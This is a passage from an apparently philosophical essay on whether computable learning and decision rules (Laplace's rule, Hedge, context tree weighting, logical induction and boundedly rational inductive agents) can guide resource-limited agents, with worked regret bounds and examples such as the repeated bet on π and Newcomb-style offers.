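A rival model, adapted from Thomas Icard, keeps the samples and all the mathematics but identifies the diner's preferences with her tendency to draw those samples. Similarly, balls falling through the rows of pegs in a Galton box pile up in a bell curve, although the box contains no picture of the curve. On this model, the diner's choices always match her preferences, but her preferences don't obey the rule.

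The two models take the same inputs and produce the same choices, so no observation of the diner's behaviour can favour one over the other. An ideal agent has consistent preferences and acts on them, and Aronowitz sees no principled way to decide which matters more. Ideal decision theory concerns only what an agent does in each situation, so it doesn't specify what a preference consists of inside the agent. Studying the diner's brain wouldn't decide between the models without a theory of what it takes for a brain to represent a preference. Simplicity favours one model or the other only when someone's choices are extremely regular or extremely erratic.

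Aronowitz hopes the problem has a solution. Until someone finds one, it is risky to claim that an agent's inner workings are a shortened version of the ideal's. Claims about results are safer, because on either model one can count how often the diner switches and measure how much worse her dinners are.

### Shortfalls with a known size

An approximation gives guidance when a bound relates the size of its shortfall to the resources used. The π series have such bounds. When the terms of a sum alternate in sign and keep shrinking, the error is smaller than the first term left out. After ten terms of Leibniz's series, the bound is 4/21, or about 0.19, and it falls below 0.001 only after 2,000 terms. Four terms of Machin's formula are enough for a bound of about 0.001. Someone with time for only ten terms can therefore choose Machin's formula in advance, without knowing π.

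Some agents can plan with a known limit on how far they fall short of the ideal. Suppose a robot knows exactly what its actions lead to, each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and every step of delay makes a reward count for 10% less. The most it could collect is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If it follows the best plan for the next h steps and ignores everything after them, it misses at most 10 × 0.9^h. With two actions to choose from at each step, planning 20 steps ahead means comparing about a million plans, and the shortfall is at most about 1.2. Planning 30 steps ahead means comparing about a billion plans, for a shortfall of at most about 0.42. The robot's designer can decide whether the difference is worth a thousand times as much computing. The same reasoning gives no useful limit in chess, where the only reward comes at the end of the game.

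Leike (2017) proposes the much weaker condition that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, as Solomonoff's predictions are, arguing that theories of perfect agents are "useless if they cannot be approximated in practice". This condition excludes some hopeless ideals, but it doesn't establish how good the current estimate is when the agent has to act. For Solomonoff induction, this can't be established, because no program can determine when its estimates are close enough.

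## Search spaces small enough for a feasible rule to lie outside them

Nostalgebraist's conclusion leaves one way for a theory built on search to guide an agent. Its search space S has to be weak enough to leave something feasible outside it, and what is outside has to be worth following. That gives three conditions:

1. The agent can run the search rule R within its limits.
2. R is not a member of S.
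3. R provably does nearly as well as the best member of S, whatever the agent observes.

"Nearly as well" means that R's regret grows more slowly than the number of predictions, so the average shortfall per prediction shrinks towards zero. The mixture over all computable predictors meets the last two conditions but not the first. A rule that always repeats the last observation can meet the first two, but there is no reason to trust it. A few well-known rules meet all three.

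### Laplace's rule

Let S be the predictors with a fixed bias θ. Laplace's rule, the equal-weight mixture over them, meets the first two conditions, since it is easy to compute and lies outside S. Checking the third requires the probability it gives to a whole sequence x, with k ones among its n outcomes. The predictor with bias θ gives x the probability θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k), and the mixture gives x the average of these probabilities, which is a standard integral:

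P(x) = k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

The mixture's probability that the next outcome is a one is P(x1) / P(x). Adding a one to the sequence turns k! into (k + 1)! and (n + 1)! into (n + 2)!, and everything else cancels, leaving the familiar (k + 1)/(n + 2).

The general bound for mixtures, −log w, doesn't help with the third condition, because S contains a continuous range of biases and none of them has a positive starting weight. Counting gives a short proof instead. Let C be the number of orders in which k ones can turn up among n outcomes. A fixed-bias predictor gives each of these orders the same probability, and the probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so even the best bias gives x at most 1/C. The formula for P(x) equals 1/((n + 1)C), so Laplace's rule gives x at least 1/(n + 1) of the probability that the best bias gives it, and its regret is at most log(n + 1).

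Suppose eight ones arrive, followed by two zeros. Laplace's rule gives the ones probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9, which multiply to 1/9. It gives the zeros 1/10 and 2/11. The whole sequence gets probability 1/495, or about 0.00202, as it would in any other order. The best fixed bias is 0.8, which gives the sequence 0.8^8 × 0.2^2, or 0.00671. This is 3.32 times as much, so the regret is 1.73 bits. The bound is log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, and it grows to only about 20 bits after a million outcomes.

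Ten ones in a row would reach the bound exactly, since a bias of 1 gives them probability 1 and Laplace's rule gives them 1/11. A variant called the *Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator* adds a half to each count instead of one, so it predicts a one with probability (k + 1/2)/(n + 1). It loses 2.5 bits on the ten ones, but does slightly worse than Laplace's rule on the eight ones and two zeros. Its regret never exceeds ½ log n + 1 bits. According to *Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information* (2021), the best possible guarantee grows like ½ log n, so the guarantee for Laplace's rule also grows logarithmically, but with a larger constant factor.

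Another derivation of Laplace's rule uses no averaging. It adds a hypothetical one to the data as the next outcome and finds the best-fitting bias, which assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 1) to a one. Adding a zero instead gives a bias that assigns probability (n − k + 1)/(n + 1) to a zero. Rescaling these two probabilities to add up to 1 gives (k + 1)/(n + 2) for a one. Ollivier (2015), in *Laplace's rule of succession in information geometry*, uses this construction to approximate Bayesian predictors for other families of models, where averaging over θ may take a lot of computation.

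### Hedge

Laplace's rule is cheap because the members of its S are so alike. *Hedge* is a rule for a pool of N predictors that may have nothing in common. The literature calls them experts, though they are usually programs. In each round every expert suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and the steps are:

1. Give each expert a starting weight of 1/N.
2. In each round, pick an expert at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and follow it.
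3. At the end of the round, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η is a positive number called the learning rate.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and start the next round.

The learner's expected loss in a round is the weighted average of the experts' losses. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, bound the total in two parts. Suppose first that nobody rescales the weights. An expert with total loss L ends up with a weight of e^(−ηL)/N, and the sum of all the weights, W, is at least as large as the best expert's weight. So −(ln W)/η is at most the best expert's loss plus (ln N)/η. The second part is the gap between this quantity and the learner's loss. An inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding limits the gap to η/8 per round. After T rounds, the regret is therefore at most

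(ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A high learning rate makes the first term small, because the weights move quickly away from bad experts, but it makes the second term large, because they also move away from good experts that have had bad luck. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where the two terms are equal and add up to √(T ln N / 2).

With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.074. At that rate, an expert ten units behind another has a little less than half its weight, and one a hundred units behind has less than a thousandth. Each term of the bound is about 93, so Hedge loses at most about 186 units more than the best expert, or 0.019 per round. A million experts would raise the bound only to 263. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) first prove a bound twice as large, √(2T ln N), and leave the tighter one as an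 exercise. The learner has to know T in advance to set the rate. If she doesn't, she can guess a number of rounds and restart with double the guess whenever it runs out, which makes the bound somewhat worse.

Hedge is closely related to the mixtures. If the loss is logarithmic and η is 1, its weights are exactly the Bayesian ones.

Always following the expert with the best record so far is a simpler rule that is also feasible and outside the pool, but it fails the third condition. De Rooij and colleagues give an example with two experts. One has losses of ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other has 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second round onwards, the expert in the lead always loses one unit. Over 10,000 rounds the rule loses nearly 10,000 units, while each expert loses about 5,000. With two experts and that many rounds, Hedge's regret is at most 59. Following the leader works very well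 on easier data, and often beats Hedge, for example when each expert's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and one expert is best on average. An agent who is confident that her data are like that can reasonably ignore the guarantee.

Whether Hedge is feasible depends on N. The machine with 100 steps per prediction could run five 10-step programs and spend the other 50 steps on their weights, but it could not run hundreds of them. In many applications N is enormous, for example when each expert is a route through a road network. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) shows that a device that instantly names the best expert in hindsight would help, but the total computing time would still have to grow with √N. If the experts are all the subsets of 60 items, N is about 10^18 and √N is about a billion. A program can do much better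 only if the experts are related in some way it can exploit.

### Context tree weighting

*Context tree weighting*, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, uses such a relation. Each member of its S is a tree that predicts the next bit from the last few. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with three leaves. One applies when the last bit is 1, one when the last two bits are 10, and one when they are 00. Each leaf holds a probability that the next bit is 1. The leaf for 10 holds 0.3, so after 1110 the tree predicts a 1 with probability 0.3.

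A tree is either a single leaf or a split with a smaller tree on each side, so the number of possible shapes with depth at most D is 1 plus the square of the number with depth at most D − 1. For maximum depths of 0 through 5, the counts are 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330. Hedge would need a weight for each shape.

Context tree weighting averages over all of them with a recursion. A context c is a string of recent bits. KT(c) is the probability that a single Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator gives to all the bits that have followed c so far, and P(c) is the probability that the mixture gives to the same bits. Then

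P(c) = ½ KT(c) + ½ P(0c) P(1c),

where 0c and 1c are the contexts that reach one bit further back. The first half covers the possibility that the tree stops at c, and the second half covers every way of splitting it. A five-bit context can't split, so there P(c) is just KT(c). Multiplying out the recursion from the top gives one term for the single leaf and one for every pair of smaller trees, which is 1 + 677 × 677 = 458,330 terms. But nobody has to multiply it out. There are only 63 contexts of up to five bits, and each new bit follows exactly six of them: the empty context, the last bit, the last two bits, and so on up to the last five. The program updates those six nodes and leaves the rest alone.

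The method also meets the third condition. Each node of a tree reduces its starting weight by one bit, except for leaves at the maximum depth, which don't reduce it. Learning the probabilities at a tree's m leaves adds a further loss of at most m(½ log(n/m) + 1) bits over n predictions (for n at least m).

A tree with one split predicts every bit of the sequence 0101..., on which Laplace's rule lost about 1,005 bits in a thousand steps. The tree has three nodes, two of them leaves, so context tree weighting loses at most 3 + 2(½ log 500 + 1), or 14 bits, once it has five bits to start from.

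Veness and colleagues enlarged S without making the calculation grow any faster by letting the mixture switch between models partway through the data. With two models and 1,000 bits, for example, there are 2^1,000 possible sequences of models, and a rule that keeps only two weights can average over all of them. If the best sequence switches once, the regret against it is at most 22 bits. They built switching into the trees and got consistently better compression on the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of test files.

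### Learners that may leave the class

In learning theory, a *proper* learner must return a hypothesis from the class it is judged against. An *improper* learner may return a hypothesis from outside the class, but it must still do nearly as well as the best one inside. This freedom can make an otherwise infeasible learning problem feasible for a computer.

*On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) describes a class of hypotheses that no computable learner can learn properly, that is, by always returning a member of the class. Each hypothesis answers yes or no to every whole number. Hypothesis i answers yes to 2i, and also to 2i + 1 if program i eventually halts when run on its own number. It answers no to everything else. A computer can apply any one of these hypotheses, since each has at most two yeses, but no program can list them all, because the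 list would solve the halting problem. An improper learner, which may return hypotheses from outside the class, can consider every hypothesis with at most two yeses and return one that makes the fewest errors on the sample. This larger class includes the original one, so with enough data the result is very probably almost as good as the best hypothesis in either class.

Sterkenburg also proves that this trick has limits. In his second example, hypothesis s answers yes to x if program x halts on its own number within s steps. A computer can list these hypotheses and apply them. The class is small by the usual measure, the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Its VC dimension is 1, because raising s can only change answers from no to yes, so no hypothesis answers yes to the slower of two programs and no to the faster. A learner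 with no computational limits can learn any class with a finite VC dimension, but no computable learner can learn this one, even improperly.

The proof is another diagonal argument. Such a learner would let us compute, for any large enough group of programs, a pattern of yeses and noes that no hypothesis in the class produces. We could then write a group of programs that compute the pattern for their own group and halt or run forever to match it. But after enough steps some hypothesis in the class does produce that pattern, which is a contradiction.

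So a search space can be statistically very small and still leave no feasible rule that competes with it. Whether such a rule exists can also depend on how the data arrive. Hazan and Koren cite a 1990 result by Avrim Blum, which assumes that certain codes are hard to break. Under that assumption, an improper learner can learn a certain class quickly from random examples, but no efficient learner can handle that class when it has to predict one case at a time in an order chosen by an opponent.

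### What the guarantee depends on

All of these guarantees are relative to S. If every member of S predicts badly, R can predict badly too and still satisfy its bound. Rathmanner and Hutter mention that Laplace's rule gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance. The arithmetic is right, but the rule wrongly assumes that the chance of surviving a year is the same at every age.

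A larger S can still exclude a feasible rule that predicts better than anything in it. In one repeating 64-bit pattern, every string of six bits appears exactly once per cycle. After any five bits, the next is equally often 0 or 1, so no tree of depth five beats a fair coin, but a tree of depth six predicts every bit.

The theory can't determine which S to use, and the no-free-lunch theorems show why. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who guesses each morning, from the previous days alone, whether her oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one.

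David Wolpert, who proved some of the original theorems, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this because the average gives every history the same probability, which amounts to assuming that the past holds no information about the future. They accept a weaker conclusion, that no method whose only input is data can succeed wherever some other method would.

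Their answer is that most good methods take two inputs, the data and a model, and the model serves as S here. We can't reasonably expect such a method to work with every model, but we can expect it to do as well as the model allows. For example, choosing the hypothesis in the model that makes the fewest errors on the data comes with this guarantee, while choosing the one that makes the most errors does not. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) calls this a justification relative to the model, and adds that no model has an absolute justification.

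This seems to be the right account of Laplace's rule and Hedge. Their advice is conditional. If an agent thinks that something in S will do well, she should combine the members of S in this way. She can follow that advice, and the comparison with following the leader shows that it isn't trivial. But she also needs a justification for thinking that something in S will do well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that each such justification may rest on another assumption, and so on without end. They plausibly regard local assumptions as closer to how people actually investigate things than one enormous assumption about the uniformity of nature, but relying on local assumptions doesn't stop the regress.

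### Making S larger

An agent who can't decide between two search spaces could use both. Suppose one space contains the fixed-bias predictors and the other contains trees of depth five. She can run Laplace's rule and context tree weighting side by side, give each a starting weight of one half, and lose at most one bit more than the better of the two. She could also add trees of depth six, or any other method she has the resources to run.

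If she keeps adding, she eventually returns to where nostalgebraist started. If S is all 1,000 programs that the machine with 100 steps could run, the machine can't run R, and the first condition fails. Structure of the kind that context tree weighting exploits can postpone this for a long time, but a set that contains everything feasible has no such structure to offer, since it also contains every program that has nothing in common with the others. (Some theories keep S as large as the set of all efficiently computable hypotheses and allow R slightly more computation than any of them.)

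The agent might instead let S grow as she learns of new methods. Philosophers have debated this possibility in response to Gerhard Schurz, who bases a justification of induction on results like Hedge's. He argues that a learner who weights the available methods by their past success will do nearly as well as the best of them. Like Reichenbach, he does not claim that induction will succeed. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, objects that people keep inventing new methods, so the argument needs a kind of optimality that holds for a growing pool. A reply, *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), extends the theorem to pools that grow less than exponentially with time.

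Hedge's bound, √(T ln N / 2), guarantees that average regret shrinks towards zero only if N grows more slowly than exponentially in T. If N grows like T², ln N grows like 2 ln T, and the bound divided by T still shrinks towards zero. If N doubles every round, ln N is proportional to T and so is the bound, so the average regret may never shrink.

Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, give algorithms for experts that turn up without warning. The learner's regret against a newcomer counts only from the round in which it arrives. Suppose one new expert arrives in every round, and the loss is logarithmic. Against the expert that arrived in round 1,000, the regret by round 10,000 is at most about 13 bits. This is a very good guarantee, and it deals with much of Sterkenburg's objection. (*Identification and indetermination in the meta-inductive approach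 to induction*, a later critique of Schurz, nevertheless still counts the expanding pool among the serious challenges to his approach.)

But the computation in each round is proportional to the number of experts present, which by then is 10,000. An agent with a fixed budget will have to stop admitting experts or start dropping them, and she can't tell from the regret bound which ones she can do without.

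### Where better spaces come from

Nostalgebraist remarks that most of the excitement in machine learning has been about base spaces of models. This remark is most damaging here because, if he is right, the three conditions produce good advice about the less important part of the problem.

A defender could reply that the rule was never supposed to supply the space. Hedge works with any set of experts, so it is still useful to someone who has one, and it would be odd to reject it for not supplying them. This is a fair defence of Hedge, but it gives up on the larger ambition. Someone who wanted a theory of ideal rationality presumably wanted it to address which hypotheses a rational agent takes seriously.

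She could also question how separate the two parts are. Nobody would have used 458,330 trees as a search space if averaging over them had required running each one. The recursion made that space practical, and the switching rule made a larger one practical with almost the same amount of computation. In these cases people got a better S because somebody had found a better R. Nostalgebraist's remark is compatible with examples like these, since it is a judgement about the history of a field rather than a count of its advances.

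The examples don't quite answer him. The recursion averages over trees efficiently, but it does so even on data that trees predict badly. People chose trees because they already believed that the next bit of a file usually depends on the last few. Sterkenburg recommends thinking hard about which assumptions a learning method has and which it ought to have. That is sensible, but it requires learning about the data. Someone who knew about the 64-bit pattern would set the depth to six, but she could not have learned to do so from any regret bound for trees of depth five.

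## Learning criteria that need slightly more computation than the strategies they test

If an agent keeps adding strategies to S until it contains everything she could run, she can no longer run R. She could stop just short of that point. For example, her time for each decision could grow as she goes along, and S could contain every strategy that needs a little less time than she has. Two theories of rationality rely on giving R more time than the members of S, though they differ enormously in how much more. Logical induction is about what to believe, and the theory of boundedly rational inductive agents is about what to choose.

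### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone whose beliefs break those laws, as with Dora's forecasts of rain. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that requiring people to be safe from every such bookmaker is implausibly strong. A bookmaker who has computed a digit of π can guarantee a profit from anyone who hasn't, so only a logically omniscient person is safe.

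*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a weaker standard, that no bookmaker with limited computing time should be able to win without limit. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim is worth a dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.3 is a price of 30 cents. Every day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved claims. The traders are programs that compute their buy and sell orders for day n in a number of steps at most polynomial in n. A trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit while its possible losses never pass some fixed amount. A value is possible if it results from an assignment of true and false to the claims that simple propositional logic doesn't yet rule out. A market that none of these traders exploits is a *logical inductor*.

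Many good habits of reasoning follow from this condition. If a claim's price swung between 40 and 60 cents for ever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must eventually settle. If "Goldbach's conjecture is true" cost 30 cents and its negation 50, a trader could pay 80 cents for both and be sure of a dollar without knowing any number theory. If the traders can't predict some sequence of remote digits of π, even using the market's prices, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents.

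This S differs from the pools that Hedge and Laplace's rule work with because its traders are not rival sets of prices. A logical inductor has to limit how much each trader can gain, rather than do nearly as well as the best one.

The known algorithm does this by combining the traders into one and choosing prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. Suppose one trader orders 0.8 − p shares of a claim at price p, and another orders 3(0.4 − p), where a negative order is a sale. At 50 cents the first buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3, so their orders cancel and the combined trader can't profit whether the claim is true or false. On day n the algorithm combines the first n traders on a list of all of them, each with a budget and a weight. It then searches for prices that limit the combined trader's possible gain that day to 2^−n dollars, so the total of these gains stays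 below one dollar.

Balancing prices always exist if the traders' orders change smoothly as prices change. No price would balance the orders of a trader that bought one share below 50 cents and sold one at 50 cents or above, so the rules exclude such traders.

### The cost of running the market

The algorithm searches for prices by brute force. If the day's trades involve 40 claims and it tries prices to the nearest cent, there are 101^40, or about 10^80, possible price lists. The paper gives no exact running time, because that depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices, but Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal". They compare their algorithm to Solomonoff induction and don't intend it for practical use.

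The market has to use somewhat more computation than the traders. If it computed its prices in polynomial time, a trader could work out in advance the day-n price of the claim "the price of this claim on day n is below 50 cents". If that price is below 50 cents, the claim is true and the trader buys. Otherwise the claim is false and the trader sells. The trader gains at least 50 cents a share either way, and can limit its risk by waiting for the theorem prover to settle one claim before trading on the next. The market therefore isn't a logical inductor. This is essentially Putnam's construction with money, and it shows that R lies outside the class of polynomial-time programs. It doesn't show that R has to be as slow as the known algorithm.

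The choice of polynomial time is fairly arbitrary. The follow-up post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that a logical inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on (day 2^(2^n) for each n) form a logical inductor for traders that have exponential time. Those days are so far apart that a trader with time polynomial in the day number has time exponential in n. The converse can fail, because prices that form an exponential-time inductor on those days might never settle on the days in between.

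The proof implies a finite bound on the traders' gains. Trader number k, with a budget of b dollars, can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With a budget of one dollar, the limit is 12 dollars for the first trader and about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars for the hundredth, which offers very little protection. No program can calculate how long learning will take. If a program could name, for every provable claim and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of a dollar, checking prices against that schedule would reveal which claims are provable. No program can determine that in general.

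A logical inductor also doesn't make decisions. An agent could take whichever action has the highest expected reward according to its prices, but nothing ever corrects the prices that concern what would happen if she took an action she never takes.

### Promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a theory of choice that doesn't depend on such prices. In each round, their agent sees a finite set of options, chooses one and estimates its reward, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't use the rewards of the options she didn't take. Each member of S, which they call a hypothesis, likewise recommends an option and promises a reward.

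Without the promises, an agent who followed whichever hypothesis had earned the most could choose badly. Suppose she picks from a set of numbers and receives the number she picks. Odd rounds offer 0.1 and 0.4, and even rounds offer 0.6 and 0.9. One hypothesis recommends the largest number. Another recommends the smallest number above a half, or the largest number if none is above a half. If she happens to test the first only in odd rounds and the second only in even rounds, she will see averages of 0.4 and 0.6 and prefer the second, which is worse. Promises solve this, because the first hypothesis can promise 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds, and keep that promise whenever she tests it.

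She must meet two criteria. The first, *no overestimation*, requires the average of her estimates minus her rewards to be at most zero in the limit. The second, *coverage*, requires her to have evidence against any hypothesis she keeps rejecting. She rejects a hypothesis in any round in which it promises more than she estimates, and she tests it in any round in which she takes the option it recommends. Its record is the sum, over its tests, of the reward minus the promise. She covers a hypothesis if she rejects it only finitely many times, or if its record falls without limit over the rounds in which she rejects it. A *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, doesn't overestimate and covers every hypothesis in S.

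An agent can easily meet either demand alone, by always estimating 1 so that she never rejects anything, or by always estimating 0 so that she never overestimates. To meet both, she must raise her estimates to the rewards that the reliable hypotheses predict, and then earn rewards as high as those estimates.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by giving each hypothesis an account, which starts at zero, and holding an auction in every round:

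1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or everything in its account if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and her estimate is the winning bid.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance. In round n, hypothesis number i might get n⁻¹i⁻², or 1/(n × i²).

No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so no account ever goes below zero. The hypotheses together can therefore never lose more than they have received in allowances. In each round, the winner loses the agent's estimate minus her reward, so her total overestimation is at most the total allowance. The allowances for round n add up to (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...)/n, or about 1.645/n. After 10,000 rounds the total is about 16.1, so she has overestimated by at most about 0.0016 per round on average.

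Coverage holds because the total allowance each hypothesis receives grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... does. When the agent rejects a hypothesis, that hypothesis has promised more than the winning bid. It can't have bid its full promise, so its account must have held less than 1. It has therefore lost nearly all of its allowance in the rounds it won, which were its tests. If the agent keeps rejecting the hypothesis while the total allowance grows, the hypothesis's record must fall without limit.

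The theorem lets the designer choose another allowance. With 1/(√n × i²), for example, later hypotheses get money much sooner, but the agent may overestimate by more.

| Allowance in round n | Rounds until hypothesis 2 has received 1 | Hypothesis 3 | Hypothesis 10 | Limit on average overestimation after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(n × i²) | 31 | 4,550 | about 10^43 | 0.0016 |
| 1/(√n × i²) | 7 | 27 | about 2,600 | 0.033 |

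A hypothesis with little money can still win if the others bid little. But with the slower allowance, if the tenth hypothesis on the list needs to bid close to 1, accumulating enough money may take longer than the age of the universe. The proof holds for both allowances, so the designer has to judge how to order the list and how large to make the allowance.

### The size of the gap

The auction seems to require running infinitely many hypotheses in every round. To avoid this, Oesterheld and colleagues withhold a hypothesis's allowance until some later round, and the agent can ignore the hypothesis until then. She can add new hypotheses as slowly as she likes, provided that she eventually adds each one.

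Let g(t) be a number of steps for round t, such as t². A hypothesis is O(g(t))-computable if it never needs more than some fixed multiple of g(t) steps. Two theorems measure how much more an agent needs to cover all of these hypotheses:

- If g(t) grows at least as fast as log t, a program can be a BRIA that covers them all in O(g(t)q(t)) steps. Here q(t) can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly, as long as it is easy enough to compute.
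- No BRIA that covers them all is O(g(t))-computable, provided that in infinitely many rounds she has at least two options and estimates less than 1.

The proof of the second theorem is another diagonal argument. If the agent were O(g(t))-computable, there would also be an O(g(t))-computable hypothesis that runs the agent, recommends an option she doesn't take, and promises 1. Its promise would exceed her estimate infinitely often, and she would never test it, so she would have no evidence against it and wouldn't cover it.

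These theorems make nostalgebraist's third step precise for this S. R is outside S, as he said, and a theory that covers everything an agent of a given power could do must use more computation than that agent has, but the excess can be as little as one likes. If q(t) is log₂ log₂ t, the extra factor is 4 in round 65,536 and only about 6 in round 10^18. An agent with t² steps can therefore cover every hypothesis that needs t²/q(t) steps, and she can run R herself. The strategies she leaves out are those that need almost all of her time.

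This satisfies his condition that R should be feasible and lie outside S, and few would call this S weak. It seems to be the best answer to him among theories built on search. But the small factor is less impressive than it looks, because an extra factor of 6 leaves room for only about six hypotheses, each running to its time limit. In round 10^18 she might still be considering only the first six on her list, and the slower q grows, the longer she takes to reach the others. The theorems also don't apply to the machine that always has 100 steps, because its time never grows.

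### The bet on π, repeated

In a repeated version of the bet on π, the agent chooses in each round t between the value of the 2^t-th binary digit and a guaranteed payment x, which changes from round to round. The digit's position doubles each round so that she can't keep up by computing the digits. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are unpredictable for agents with limited time, so the solution assumes they are.

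One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly x. Its advice is not especially good, but its promise is always met, so its record never falls below zero. If the agent covers this hypothesis, she can reject it only finitely many times, and her estimates must eventually be at least x in every round.

Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, her tests of this hypothesis will earn a half on average. After 10,000 tests, the expected total is 100 more than promised, while luck typically moves the total by about 50 either way. The expected surplus grows faster than the effect of luck, so the record rises without limit and the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same is true for 0.499 and every other promise below a half.

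Her estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of x and 0.5. Since she can't overestimate, she has to earn that much on average. If x alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, she has to average 0.55. Always taking the payment would earn only 0.5, as would always taking the digit. To earn 0.55, she must take the digit when x is 0.4 and the payment when it is 0.6, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Most people would call this policy sensible, and the argument for it doesn't require her to know any digit in advance.

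Exaggerated promises do only limited damage. Suppose x is always 0.6 and the first hypothesis on the list recommends the digit and promises 1. Once the hypothesis that accurately promises 0.6 can afford to bid that much, the first has to pay more than 0.6 to win. It gets back a half on average, so its average loss per win is at least 0.1. With the slower allowance it receives about 9.8 in 10,000 rounds, so it can win only about 98 of them.

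### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Logical omniscience is impossible for the agent in the bet on π, and in the *Simplified Adversarial Offer* it leads to a contradiction. One option, a₀, pays a half for certain. The other, a₁, pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this very problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is deterministic, knows every logical fact, including what her own program will choose, and always takes the better option. If her program chooses a₀, then a₁ pays 1 and is better. If it chooses a₁, then a₁ pays 0 and a₀ is better. Either way she takes the worse option, which contradicts the assumption, so no such agent exists.

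A BRIA who faces this offer repeatedly avoids this problem. The hypothesis "take a₀ and expect a half" always delivers the reward it predicts, so her estimates must eventually be at least a half, and so must her average reward. Since she gets nothing when she takes a₁, she must take a₀ in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

The hypothesis "take a₁ and expect 1" keeps predicting a higher reward than she does, so she has to keep testing it forever. But it loses its whole bid in each test. If it is first on the list, it can outbid the honest hypothesis only about 19 times in 10,000 rounds. She never has to decide what reward a₁ would have given in a round in which she took a₀, the question that trapped the omniscient agent.

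Theories based on regret do address that question. They assign a regret of 1/2 per round to an agent who always takes a₀, because a₁ would have yielded 1. An agent who takes a₁ has the same regret, because a₀ would have yielded 1/2. No deterministic agent can make her average regret shrink here, but an agent can if she has a source of randomness that the offer can't depend on. Oesterheld and colleagues don't want to require randomness, partly because minimising regret can mean minimising reward. Suppose a₁ yields 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes a₁, and a₂ always yields p/4 more than a₁. An agent who always takes a₁ earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one who always takes a₂ earns 0.25 with no regret.

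A deterministic BRIA learns to take a₁ and earn the 0.75. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which the rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Decision theorists have long disagreed about this problem, and some would take a₂ because, whatever the prediction, its reward is never lower than that of a₁. Favoring a₁, as the BRIA criterion does, seems reasonable for an agent who learns only from the rewards she gets, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that rational choice is about the rewards she could have had.

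### Choices that sacrifice the future

The criterion is deliberately *myopic*, since a promise concerns only the reward for the current round. In some problems, this forces a BRIA to do worse. Suppose that in each round she can spend or save. Saving earns no reward in that round, while spending earns a reward of 1 if she saved in the previous round and 0.4 otherwise. Alternating between saving and spending averages 0.5 per round, but always spending averages only 0.4.

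One hypothesis always recommends spending and promises exactly what spending will pay. Its promises are always accurate, so a BRIA's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the promised amounts. Whenever she saves, she gets nothing after estimating at least 0.4. If she saved in any fixed share of rounds, she would overestimate on average, so the criterion requires her to stop saving almost entirely. She could avoid this if each decision were a plan for several rounds, but somebody would have to set up her decisions that way.

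### Two agents in a game

Because BRIAs can reason about agents like themselves without contradiction, Oesterheld and colleagues also let two of them play a game repeatedly. One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each player can therefore guarantee herself 0.2 by defecting. They prove a *folk theorem* for BRIAs, which is that two of them can converge to a pattern of play arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each player more than she can guarantee herself. Conversely, if S contains at least the simplest hypotheses, neither player will average less than her guaranteed amount in the long run.

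Mutual cooperation is therefore possible, even though each agent cares only about the current round. Learners that minimise regret, by contrast, end up defecting in this game. But the same theorem also allows a pattern in which Ann defects in half the rounds and Bea always cooperates. Ann's average payoff is then 0.8 and Bea's is 0.3, but Bea is as rational as Ann by this criterion.

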